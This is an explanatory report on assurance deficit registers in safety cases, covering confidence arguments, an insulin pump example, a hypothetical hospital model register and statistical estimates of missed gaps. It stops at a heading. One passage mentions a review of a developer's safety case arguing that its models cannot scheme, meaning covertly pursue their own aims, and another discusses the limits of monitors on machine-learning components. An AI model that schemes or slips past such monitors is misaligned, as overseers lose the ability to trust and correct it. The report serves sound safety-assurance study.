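# Are assurance deficit registers meaningful when failure modes are poorly understood?

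## What is an assurance deficit register?

An assurance deficit register is a maintained list of the gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in an argument that a system is safe. Each entry records one gap, a judgement of how much it matters and a decision on what to do about it. The idea comes from safety engineering, which is applied to nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices. It builds on the field's older practice of writing safety cases.

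### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Usually the organisation that wants to run the system writes the case, and a regulator or customer reads it before giving permission. In Britain, for example, anyone operating a nuclear installation needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the standard licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case and to identify the conditions and limits that safety requires. *Guidance on the Implementation of an Objectives-Driven, Risk-Informed, and Case-Assured Framework* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at NASA, where the supplier of a spacecraft submits an "assurance case", the more general name for such an argument,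 at each major review. NASA officials rely on it when they decide whether the project may continue.

Most safety cases are structured as a tree. The top claim is a statement such as "the system is acceptably safe to operate". Each claim below it states that a particular hazard (a condition that can lead to harm) is under control. The author divides these claims into smaller ones until each rests on a document that a reader can inspect, such as a test report or a design analysis. The author attaches the list of hazards to the side of the tree as background information.

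### Why the argument splits in two

Evidence is seldom as good as the argument tree makes it look. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with software testing. The test cases may miss part of a safety requirement, the testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, the criterion for a correct result may be wrong, and something may corrupt the results between collection and analysis. A careful author has to answer these doubts, and at the time, authors usually put the answers in the same tree as the claims about hazards.

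The only test for including something was whether it had any possible bearing on safety, so the safety argument could grow without limit. Authors left out necessary parts because they lost sight of them in the bulk, and put in irrelevant ones just in case. Reviewers had trouble finding the weak points. Hawkins and colleagues note that Charles Haddon-Cave had already raised many of these problems in his 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

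Their remedy is to write two linked arguments. The safety argument sets out how each hazard is controlled. Everything in it must be about the system or its parts and belong to the causal chain that leads to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons to believe the safety argument and its evidence. It can cover test plans, software tools and staff competence. For example, the claim that an insulin pump sounds an alarm when it detects a blockage belongs in the safety argument, while the claim that the engineers who tested the alarm followed the procedure belongs in the confidence argument.

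*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, keeps this division and adds a third argument about conformance with standards. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) objects that confidence arguments of this type may themselves become complex. It prefers numerical estimates of confidence, though it concedes that these are controversial. Hawkins and colleagues use qualitative reasoning but leave room for others to use numbers if they find them useful. They also accept that nobody can argue for confidence in every assertion in a large case, and advise starting with the assertions that account for most of the reduction in risk.

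### What counts as an assurance deficit

Hawkins and colleagues define an assurance deficit as "any knowledge gap that prohibits perfect (total) confidence". This definition is so wide that every system has deficits. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits*, a guidance page for engineers of autonomous systems, explains that complete knowledge of a system and its environment is impossible.

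An assurance deficit is a gap in what people know about a system, whether or not the system has a fault. Suppose a program must always return a value, but nobody has analysed its code for infinite loops. The missing analysis is the deficit. Doing it may support the claim that the program always returns a value, or it may reveal a loop that counts against the claim. Hawkins and colleagues therefore compare deficits to blind spots. They see a side benefit in finding deficits, because the search for evidence against a safety argument is open-ended and a known deficit gives engineers a place to look.

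Deficits concern the assertions that an author makes, often implicitly, when building the tree. There are three kinds of assertion. Hawkins and colleagues mark each assertion on the diagram with a small black rectangle, called an "assurance claim point", which has a corresponding piece of the confidence argument.

- **Inference.** The author moves from some claims to another, for instance from "hazard 1 is under control" and "hazard 2 is under control" to "the system is acceptably safe". If nobody has studied whether the two hazards can combine, that is a deficit in the inference.
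- **Context.** The author cites background information, such as a list of failure modes (the particular ways in which a system can go wrong), and thereby asserts that it suits this equipment in this use. A list that engineers drew up for a different climate would leave a gap.
- **Evidence.** The author cites stress-test results and thereby asserts that they are enough to show that a component can bear the forces of normal operation. If nobody knows whether the testers followed the procedure, the evidence has a deficit.

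### The confidence pattern

For each assertion, the author of the confidence argument has to persuade a sceptical reader of three things:

1. There is credible support for the assertion.
2. The author has identified the assurance deficits in it.
3. The deficits that remain are acceptable.

The support in step 1 normally consists of claims about how people did the work. The author breaks these into smaller claims until no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document is positive evidence. Step 2 is a claim about the search for gaps, which Hawkins and colleagues say should be carried out "as completely as practicable". In step 3 the author shows, for each remaining deficit, that significant counter-evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the safety argument is insensitive to the gap, or both. An argument is insensitive to a gap if other parts of the case would still support the conclusion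 were the assertion false. In the example of the program, the author would ask how likely the missing analysis would be to find an infinite loop, and whether something else, such as a timer that restarts the program, would make a loop harmless.

For a piece of evidence, the author applies the pattern twice, once to show that the evidence is trustworthy and once to show that it is appropriate for the claim. Trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, but even flawless test results can come from the wrong test.

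An author who finds a deficit too large to accept has four ways to reduce it:

- change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup where nobody can show that the software is good enough;
- change the operation, for example by limiting the conditions in which people use the system;
- change the safety argument, for example by bringing in an independent source of evidence;
- produce more evidence for the confidence argument, for example by testing more of the software's functions.

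Engineers could go on collecting evidence forever without closing every gap, so at some point they have to judge that a deficit is tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues tie this judgement to risk, and hold that the effort engineers spend on a deficit should reflect the risk associated with it. Experts assess that risk by judging how likely it is that a chain of events would make the assertion false, and how badly that would damage the main argument. The University of York's slightly different list of strategies includes accepting the risk as a separate strategy. The university also points out that operators may relax a restriction later, as experience with the system fills the gap.

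How much a deficit matters depends on the rest of the case. A weakness in one part may matter little because there is strong evidence in another. But several arguments that look independent may share a deficit, so that one missing fact undermines them all. Someone has to look at the deficits together to notice this, which is a practical reason for gathering them into one list.

The rest of this report focuses on steps 2 and 3. People disagree about whether anyone can justify claiming that the deficits have been identified when the failure modes are poorly understood, and whether experts can then apply the two tests of acceptability.

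### An insulin pump

Hawkins and colleagues try the scheme on a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Five claims support it, one for each credible hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The argument also relies on four pieces of context, each of which needs its own confidence argument: the design documents, the list of credible hazards, a description of the patients and their surroundings, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use".

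The authors identify deficits in both the trustworthiness and the appropriateness of the design documents. One deficit in trustworthiness is that the word processor might have corrupted the text. The authors accept this deficit on both grounds. Counter-evidence is unlikely because users have reported no such deficiencies, and the argument is not very sensitive to the gap because engineers test the finished pump anyway, which would expose an error in the documents. A deficit in appropriateness is that patients might alter their pumps, so that the documents no longer describe the device. The authors accept this too, because there are no reports of tampering and the pump's own consistency checks would very probably detect it and raise an alarm.

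These deficits are fairly easy to deal with, because people have long experience with word processors, and an engineer can picture a tampered pump and design a check for it. The list of hazards is harder. Hawkins and colleagues state that there must be sufficient confidence that the list is "complete and correct", and warn that omitting a hazard might invalidate the safety claim, but they do not build the confidence argument for the list. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reworked the pump example ten years later and likewise chose the design documents for its detailed illustration. Elsewhere in the guidance, the group explains that an argument for the hazard list has to consider whether the process of identifying hazards was sufficient. The reader must then infer from evidence about that process how many of the hazards were found.

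Still, the split improves on the single tree, where an author could write "all hazards are completely and correctly identified" as an assumption and not defend it. Under the newer scheme, someone must defend that statement as a claim.

The next level of the pump argument contains a small example of how a list can fail. Too much insulin may reach the patient through a commanded infusion, which Hawkins and colleagues define as one that occurs at the time and in the amount the patient requested, or through an uncommanded one. Logically, these two categories cover every case. But some pumps communicate by Bluetooth, which an attacker could use to trigger a dose. If the definitions do not settle whether such a dose is commanded, both halves of the analysis may miss it.

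### Who keeps a register, and in what form

The scheme Hawkins and colleagues propose does not prescribe a register. They want engineers to identify and manage deficits, and their diagrams refer at each claim point to a set of "identified residual assurance deficits", but they do not say where to keep that set. The University of York's guidance does not require a register either. The term "assurance deficit register" is rare, and no organisation appears to publish a document under that name, though a group of related records serves part of the purpose.

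The oldest related record is the hazard log. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a procedure for military equipment, a project opens a log once hazard identification has begun and keeps it for the life of the system. The log records each hazard and the measures against it, and staff may close an entry but never delete it. This permanence would also suit an assurance deficit register, but the log records hazards rather than gaps in knowledge.

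Other records come closer to listing the gaps in assurance. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a more rigorous style of assurance case, in which authors record "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and how they dealt with each one. They use these records when they assess confidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests keeping challenges and their answers in a side-argument, partly as an audit trail and partly so that nobody has to raise the same question again.

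The most detailed template comes from *Defeater Cards* (2026), in which Gohar, Hunter and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still document defeaters in an ad hoc and inconsistent way. From the survey they derived 16 criteria for a good record. It should state, among other things, how someone found the defeater and with what expertise, how severe and likely the problem is, which component it affects, what risk remains after mitigation, and what event should trigger a review. They have tried the cards on two case studies and opened a public repository of examples, but studies with users remain to be done.

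Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a similarly named record, the "residual-incomprehension register", in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. It is part of a statement in which the person deciding whether to deploy an AI system sets out what they understand, what they don't, and whether those gaps matter. It covers that one person's understanding, whereas an assurance deficit register covers the knowledge behind the whole case. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested it with a real decision-maker.

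Anyone who sets up a register today therefore has to choose its format, and there is little agreement about which categories to use. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), a paper on the assurance of systems that combine software with physical machinery, reports that engineers find deficits difficult to identify, assess and represent. It calls for a taxonomy of deficits because existing methods may not cover every type of deficit.

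### A register for a hospital model

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient notes with a general-purpose model, an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. Doctors will read the summaries before they see patients. The safety argument consists of a list of the ways a summary could mislead a doctor and a claim that each is under control. The main evidence is a test in which graders compared the model's summaries with the original notes. The first version of the register has four entries.

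| Entry | Gap in knowledge | Assertion it weakens | Importance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | The test notes come from only two hospitals | Evidence: the results hold for other hospitals' notes | High | Test notes from more hospitals |
| D2 | Nobody tested notes in other languages | Evidence: the test covers the notes the model will receive | Medium | Restrict use to English notes |
| D3 | Nobody measured the graders' error rate | Evidence: the results are trustworthy | Medium | Have a second team regrade a sample |
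| D4 | The list of ways a summary can mislead may be incomplete | Context: the list of failure modes is complete | Not estimated | Accept for now; review after any incident |

For D1, D2 and D3, the hospital can name a study that would fill the gap and can guess roughly what the study would cost. D4 is a catch-all entry, which records that the list of failure modes may itself be incomplete. It corresponds to the claim about the pump's list of hazards, and it may cover unknown failure modes, which nobody responsible for the system has described. It is the only entry whose importance the hospital has not estimated.

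### What a deficit is not

Engineers use several neighbouring terms, sometimes loosely, and the hospital helps to tell them apart.

In the hospital, a summary that omits a patient's penicillin allergy would be a *hazard*, since a doctor might then prescribe the drug. Entry D3 instead records that the graders' error rate is unknown. Not knowing it doesn't directly injure anyone, but it weakens the hospital's reason for believing that such omissions are rare.

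A *defeater* is more specific than a deficit. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a small drone that, according to its safety case, can fly safely in current wind conditions, "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". In the hospital, somebody might object that the graders were too tired by the end of the day to notice omissions. This is a definite reason to distrust the results, whereas D3 records only that the graders' error rate is unknown. The two categories overlap, since Gohar and colleagues count gaps in evidence among defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also lists as a defeater a case that leaves certain hazards untreated, which is close to D4.

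An open-ended gap can also become a specific defeater. In a worked example from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, an author claims that all threats to a system have been identified, based on a structured brainstorm. At first, the only doubt is the general possibility that the brainstorm missed something. A challenger then names a threat that is missing from the threat register. The author answers that the threat is unrealistic where the system operates, and the claim survives.

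A *residual doubt* is one that remains when the case is finished and that somebody has accepted as tolerable. If the second team in the hospital finds that the graders missed very few serious omissions, the hospital may accept a residual doubt that the true figure is a little higher. A residual doubt may also concern the environment in which people will use a system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category for such doubts and suggests monitoring in operation as one way to manage them.

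Acceptance of a risk is useful to a reviewer only if it is explicit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. The company had named defeaters to its own case and called them important, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers had to assume that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable. They recommend checking that somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk of every defeater that remains in a safety-critical case. A register with a column for decisions would contain that information.

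An entry in an *ordinary risk register* describes a possible event, its likelihood and its consequences. The event need not involve safety. For example, the hospital might record that the supplier could withdraw the model, leaving staff to write summaries by hand for a month. But a deficit such as D1 already exists, because the test notes come from only two hospitals. The uncertainty is whether more notes would change anyone's opinion of the model.

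### The dispute

The charge against registers for poorly understood systems rests on three premises.

1. A register is informative about risk only if the people who keep it can list the gaps that matter.
2. It is informative about risk only if they can also estimate how much each gap matters.
3. When the failure modes of a system are poorly understood, they can do neither.

When a system's failure modes are poorly understood, an assurance deficit register misleads its readers, because they see a tidy list with ratings and infer that somebody knows how much risk is left.

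The first two premises correspond to steps 2 and 3 of the confidence pattern. Official guidance supports the third, but only in a weaker form than the charge needs. According to the University of York's *Identifying machine learning deviations*, engineers often find it harder to identify how a system might depart from its required behaviour when they have built it with machine learning rather than more traditional methods. Dezfuli and colleagues caution that risk analyses are "vulnerable to incompleteness" and can underestimate risk, especially for systems still in development. Neither claim means that failure modes are impossible to identify, and a system may be well understood in some respects and badly in others, as the hospital's four entries suggest.

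The three premises also do not establish the conclusion on their own. If true, they show that the register does not measure the remaining risk, but it misleads only readers who take it for such a measure. A hospital board would make that mistake if it saw D1, D2 and D3 closed and inferred that the model was three-quarters safe, but not if it read D4 as a reason for caution. Defenders of registers can therefore reply that an incomplete list still forces its authors to be honest about the gaps they know of and shows researchers where to look next, even if nobody can use it to estimate risk.

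## Can the gaps be listed when the failure modes are not known?

Nobody can write down a failure mode that nobody has thought of. If such failures cause most of the harm, a register leaves out the most important gaps, and the people who keep it cannot tell how much is missing. Suppose the hospital's model gives less weight to symptoms recorded by nurses than to those recorded by consultants. Every fact is still in the summary, so graders who look for missing or false statements would mark it correct. Entries D1, D2 and D3 would not lead anyone to this problem. Testing on notes from more hospitals and in more languages, with better graders, would only produce more good scores.

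Step 2 of the confidence pattern also starts a regress, because the author's claim to have identified the deficits itself needs support. The hospital might reply that four doctors and an engineer spent two days on the list. A sceptic can then ask whether these were the right people, whether two days were enough, and how anyone would know. Each answer is a further claim with possible gaps, and the list of those gaps may be incomplete too. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, accept that people can in principle raise doubts forever, but in practice they stop once a claim is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible.

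The regress alone is not a reason to distrust a system, because it applies equally to an insulin pump, a bridge and a kettle, and people have good reasons to trust many bridges. How much it matters depends on the evidence available when the questions stop. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) names three things that can support the claim that a list of hazards is complete: the method of analysis, the diligence of the people who used it, and the method's track record. Only the track record is independent of the team's opinion of its own work. A pump manufacturer can count the hazards that came to light after engineers analysed earlier pumps in the same way, so the regress is a minor worry for the pump. It is a serious worry for the hospital's model, because the hospital has a much shorter record to look at, and most of it concerns models that differ from the one it wants to use.

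### Doubts about steps

Defenders of registers can reply that deficits belong to the steps of an argument, which are written down, so anyone can count them and check each one. The hospital can then enter its ignorance of failure modes in the register as a doubt about the claim that the list of failure modes is complete, without naming any that are missing.

Rushby gives a precise version of this reply. Suppose an author shows that hazards 1 to *n* are under control and concludes that all hazards are under control. Critics object that there may be other hazards. Rushby would add the claim that hazards 1 to *n* are the only hazards. The conclusion then follows, and the doubt shifts to the evidence for the added claim. Rushby insists that this is not a trick, and it does help reviewers. Nobody can judge the size of a gap in the reasoning if the author cannot say what would fill it, but a reviewer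 can at least examine a particular search for hazards. Rushby thinks it is a mistake to put the reasons for believing the added claim in a separate confidence argument, as Hawkins and colleagues do, but both approaches direct the reader to the same weak point.

Goodenough and colleagues had already applied the idea to the keypad of a medical device. They named three design errors that could lead to wrong entries: a user might press two keys at once, different users might read the markings differently, and one press might register twice. Their argument relied on the rule that if the designers have dealt with all the identified errors, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. They recorded a doubt about this rule, which was that the designers may not have identified all the relevant errors. This doubt is an early catch-all entry with the same form as D4.

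The reply has two limits. A reviewer who checks every step can still overlook a gap in one of them, and some steps are not written down. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that assurance cases often contain implicit assumptions, and that people who overlook them can end up with false confidence. The hospital may be assuming that a doctor who finds something odd in a summary will open the original notes. If nobody has written that down, a reviewer who goes through the written claims one by one will miss it. So the reply establishes that people can record their ignorance of failure modes, but not whether the record is useful.

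### Does entry D4 inform anyone?

As written, D4 applies to any system, since every list of failure modes may be incomplete. It therefore gives a reader no reason to treat this model differently from any other system. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* has a similar item, under "Unknown Unknowns", on whether the authors have acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable. Any team can satisfy this item, but the example beside it is more demanding, since the team in it also describes the limits of its evidence and draws up a plan to monitor for unforeseen risks.

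A catch-all entry is more useful when it has consequences. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) let a reviewer attach a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of a case. Their software then treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. The case stays open until somebody refutes the doubt, repairs the case or the system, or accepts the doubt as a residual risk. To accept it, they must explain in writing why the risk is tolerable, considering its likelihood and impact. The hospital has not done this for D4. Its register gives the importance as "not estimated" and the decision as "accept for now", so under these rules the case would still be open.

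A vague doubt can also lead someone to the missing item. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who has installed a light and wants to show that it works. The argument covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer doubts that these three cases are enough, then notices that any of the three might work today and fail next month. The electrician had included every component but had taken "works" to mean "works now", a mistake that a longer list of parts would not have revealed.

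Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, returns to the insulin pump. The hazard log starts with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. One challenge to the argument, which closely resembles D4, is that the log may be incomplete because the process of identifying hazards was inadequate. Hawkins answers it with two arguments. A confidence argument describes the rigour of the process, the qualifications of the people who followed it and the review of their work. An operational argument shows that users know how to report new hazards and have the tools to do so. Hawkins also draws a specific challenge from experience with earlier pumps, that patients can be allergic to the materials, and adds this hazard to the log.

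The log then contains four hazards. The 2011 version of the same example had five, including electric shock, which is missing from the 2025 log. This is no criticism of the method, since Hawkins deliberately kept the example simple. But a reader who has only the 2025 list sees a challenge to its completeness, a careful response and a repaired log, and has no way of noticing the omission, which is obvious when the two lists are compared.

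A reader therefore learns very little from D4 until the hospital adds who searched, how they searched, what they found most recently, and how much they probably missed.

### How people search for gaps

The most direct method is to go through the argument one assertion at a time. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, did this with a published infusion pump case that had more than 600 elements, 96 of them claims. They worked from the top down, counted only doubts that the reviewer found credible, and found 127. The case was an intentionally incomplete draft, so a finished case might have had fewer doubts. They say they cannot judge whether 127 is high or low because they had no earlier review to compare it with.

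The reviewer began with a checklist of five general types of defeater, such as evidence against a claim or a faulty rule of inference. It soon proved too abstract to apply to concrete claims, and the reviewer found doubts more efficiently without it. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then sorted the 127 doubts into groups and made a new checklist from them. The groups resembled the three kinds of assertion in the 2011 scheme: inference, context and evidence. Such a checklist records what earlier reviewers noticed, so it helps most when the new system resembles the old ones.

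Engineers in the chemical industry developed another method, the guide-word sweep. A team combines each part of a process with a fixed set of words such as "no", "more", "other than" and "late", then asks what each combination would mean and whether it could cause harm. In the hospital, "no" could mean a summary that leaves out an allergy, "more" a diagnosis that is not in the notes, "other than" a summary of another patient's notes, and "late" an old prescription that the model presents as current. The team can sweep the evidence in the same way and ask whether the graders read no notes, only some of them, or notes other than the ones the model received.

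Guide words help people consider dull possibilities that they would otherwise skip. But someone still has to imagine what "other than" could mean for a summary, and the method covers only the parts the team has divided the process into. A pump has a reservoir, a motor and an alarm. The hospital can divide its own procedure into steps, but it has no comparable list of parts for what happens inside the model. The nurse and consultant problem might come up under "less" if someone thought to apply the word to the emphasis the model gives to each author's notes, but nothing in the method would prompt them to do so.

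Who does the searching also matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* warns that developers who build a safety case are usually trying to show that their system is safe, and that this goal distorts their judgement. The proposed remedy resembles a trial, in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue for opposite conclusions and their biases partly cancel out. The search goes through three rounds:

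1. The team attacks its own argument. It uses checklists, searches by language models, and "pre-mortems", in which members assume that the case has failed and ask for the likeliest reason.
2. Experts from elsewhere in the organisation, who did not help to build the case, look for more defeaters.
3. Outsiders such as independent researchers or government agencies do the same.

After each round, the team revises the case. To argue for outside review, the paper cites a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. One person involved said the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

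Gohar and colleagues' defeater cards also help later readers judge how complete a search was, because a systematic search is better evidence of completeness than a lucky observation. If every doubt in the hospital's register came from one conversation over lunch, readers should expect that many more are missing.

In eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons why a claim might be false and tries to remove them one by one, rather than collecting support for the claim. Goodenough and colleagues look for three kinds of reason: counter-examples to a claim, grounds for thinking that evidence is invalid, and conditions under which a rule of inference fails. They express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. For the claim that a keypad's markings are unambiguous, they list six doubts and remove four, giving a confidence of "4 out of 6". The two remaining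 doubts are whether the test users were typical and whether the conditions of use were.

This shows clearly what a successful test has achieved, because the author has to state which doubt it removes. But the score is a poor guide to completeness. An author who thinks of three doubts and removes them all scores "3 out of 3", which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, while one who works harder, finds fourteen and removes ten appears worse off. Goodenough and colleagues stress that the score is not a fraction, and they care more about the doubts that remain than about the total. But the number of remaining doubts also tends to grow when people search harder, so a short list may mean either that the system is sound or that nobody searched hard enough.

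### The demand for an indefeasible case

Under Assurance 2.0, the search for gaps may stop when the justification is *indefeasible*, a term from the theory of knowledge meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. Rushby explains the idea with a puzzle from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and a clock is normally a good reason for such a belief, but learning that the clock had stopped would overturn her justification. An engineer would fault Alice for not considering that the clock might be broken.

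In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) use indefeasibility as the stopping rule for both writing and evaluating a case. Writers and evaluators may stop when they are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. They must also record any residual doubts they accept.

Rushby first says that this standard requires that there be no new evidence that would change the belief, then adds that, more realistically, we must be unable to imagine any. This weaker version depends on what the team knows and not just on the system, and a team that knows little about a system may run out of doubts sooner than a team that knows a lot. The weaker version is therefore easiest to meet for poorly understood systems, when it ought to be hardest. Rushby's safeguard is to have several reviewers with different points of view attack the case, which helps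 as long as at least one of them knows something that the people who wrote the case do not. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect. That is one reason they allow people to have less than full confidence even in a case they have judged indefeasible.

Rushby says the standard presupposes that people can predict how the system will behave in the world, and that with enough effort they can gain almost complete insight into that behaviour. Both are plausible for traditional aircraft, because the airflow over a wing and the ways flaps and landing gear fail are well understood, and the pilots are trained. Regulators also rule out designs that would be hard to predict. A single adaptive program could adjust an aircraft's control surfaces from take-off to cruise, but manufacturers use as many as 30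 separate control programs, each with its own certification. Rushby concludes that assurance cases for autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings "cannot be watertight".

People often write an assurance case after a system has been built, and must then discover why it has the properties they claim for it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be infeasible for systems that use machine learning, because these lack the kind of structure and design that could supply the reasons. As an alternative, they mention placing the machine learning component in a larger design where people need to trust it very little.

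The hospital could do this for some failures. A simple program could compare each summary with the allergy field of the patient's record and alert the doctor if an allergy is missing. The hospital could make a strong case that no allergy in that field is left out of a summary without a warning, even if nobody understood the model. It would need to look for faults in the program and for reasons a doctor might miss the alert, and people know how to do both. But this case covers only allergies. As Hawkins observes, people can set up an effective monitor only if they know what to monitor, so the allergy program would never detect the different treatment of nurses' and consultants' notes.

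Rushby describes one kind of monitor that partly escapes this limit because nobody has to name a failure in advance. Engineers record the states a system passes through during trouble-free operation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the system enters a state unlike any of them. In the hospital, it might flag notes that differ greatly from all the notes in the test. It would not help with the nurses' notes either, because the test set was full of them and the model treated them the same way throughout.

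Rushby would keep the standard of indefeasibility even where the evidence is weak. The example is an aircraft that has lost its airspeed readings, as Air France flight 447 did in 2009 when ice blocked its sensors. The autopilot could estimate the speed from satellite positioning and recent readings. These estimates could not support strong assurance, but engineers could lower the threshold for evidence and still require themselves to consider everything that might go wrong. This works for the aircraft because engineers know which fact is missing, and for D1 because the hospital knows that it lacks notes from other hospitals. With D4, the hospital does not know which facts it lacks, so it cannot be sure that it has overlooked nothing. For a broad claim such as "no summary will mislead a doctor", indefeasibility gives the hospital a reason to keep searching, but the hospital could not honestly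 say that it had met the standard.

### Estimating what a search missed

People can sometimes estimate how many items they have missed without knowing what the items are. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later count how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called *capture–recapture*, also works for lists.

Suppose two teams search the hospital's safety case independently. One finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15, and 5 gaps are on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20 gaps, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all the gaps there are, then its 15 gaps are a quarter of the total, and the total is about 60. The general formula is

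total ≈ (first team's count × second team's count) ÷ number in common,

which here gives 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different gaps, so about 30 are still missing. An entry such as D4 that included this estimate would tell a reader far more than the bare statement that the list may be incomplete.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are small. With 3 gaps in common it would have been 100, and with 7, about 43. Somebody also has to decide whether two differently worded entries describe the same gap.

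A greater problem is that some gaps are easier to find than others, and both teams tend to find the easy ones. Suppose there are 100 gaps, 20 obvious and 80 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious gap and a 5% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 16 obvious gaps and 4 obscure ones. About 13 of these are on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31. The teams have found 27 different gaps between them, so they would conclude that only about 4 are missing, when the true number is 73. Gaps that neither team could find do not affect the calculation. The estimate is therefore too low when teams share blind spots, and close agreement between them may only mean that they think alike. The independence of two language models trained on much the same text would be doubtful. The estimate can also be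 too high, for example if doctors search one half of the case and engineers the other, because they will have few gaps in common.

In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber reported on teams at two English hospitals that had each analysed the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams used failure mode and effects analysis, in which people map a process step by step and list the ways each step can go wrong. According to *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), which summarises the study, each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. One team named 21 causes and the other 32, with 10 in common, and they did not agree on the five most important failures.

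The two teams listed about 83 different failures between them, a fifth of which appeared on both lists. Capture–recapture puts the total at 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147, so the teams would have missed about 64. The process was familiar and both drugs were well known, yet either team alone would have listed 50 failures with no sign that a second team would add 33 more.

A follow-up study, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared the lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 9 were of types that neither team had listed. Seven of these were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. A senior doctor who read the results also noticed that the teams had not listed failure to check for allergies. The numbers are small and staff do not report every incident, so 9 out of 22 only roughly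 indicates how much the lists lacked. But omitted doses are a clear example of a failure that both teams missed. Because they were on neither list, they could not affect the overlap, and the estimate of 147 could not reveal them.

Omitted doses were missing from the lists, although they were a known failure mode that other staff in the same hospitals had been reporting for years. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams probably need sources of information besides their own experience. Finding gaps of this kind takes little work, because someone can compare the list with the incident database. A new model in its first month has no such database, so the people assessing it would have to borrow records from similar systems.

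Once a system is in use, a second method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, can be applied. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose staff have recorded 200 misleading summaries and sorted them by type, and 30 are of types that have occurred only once. Any of those 30, but none of the others, would have counted as a new type if it had come last, so the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. Unlike capture–recapture, this method estimates how often new types will turn up, not how many there are. The 15% might come from three fairly common types or a thousand rare ones.

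The estimate holds only if the next failure comes from the same mixture as the earlier ones. If the supplier replaces the model with a new version, or the hospital starts using it in the children's ward, the old record may be a poor guide. The estimate also depends on how finely staff sort the failures. If they file every missing fact under "omission", few types will occur only once and the estimate will drop towards zero, even though the model has not changed. And staff can count only the failures they notice. A doctor may not notice that a well-written summary plays down a nurse's observation, and so never report it.

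Neither estimate accounts for severity. The chance of a new type of failure would be 15% whether that failure was a misspelt ward name or a missed sign of sepsis.

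## Can the effect of a gap on risk be estimated?

The hospital's ratings of D1, D2 and D3 need a basis, and D4 has no rating. Under the confidence pattern, a deficit can be accepted if either counter-evidence is unlikely or sensitivity is low. Hawkins and colleagues label this choice "at least 1-of-2" on their diagram.

Both tests depend on someone's idea of how the claim could be false. This is manageable for D3, because an expert can imagine tired graders or ambiguous instructions, has probably seen both in other studies, and can guess how often they spoil results.

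Experts cannot picture the failures that D4 concerns, because any failure they could describe would already be on the list. They have only indirect evidence, such as how hard people searched and how much similar searches have missed. The sensitivity test also goes badly for D4, because the graders marked the summaries against the list and their results give no protection against a failure that is not on it. A doctor who reads the original notes might provide some protection.

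The insulin pump example relied partly on a lack of reported trouble. How reassuring that is depends on how likely someone would have been to notice and report a problem. People are likely to notice and report a corrupted document, but unlikely to do so for a misleading summary that reads well.

Risk depends on both likelihood and consequence, so a small chance that a claim is false is reassuring only if the consequences are limited. An author who uses the "1-of-2" rule to pass a deficit on likelihood alone still has to consider the possible harm when deciding what counts as "unlikely enough".

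### The hospital's total

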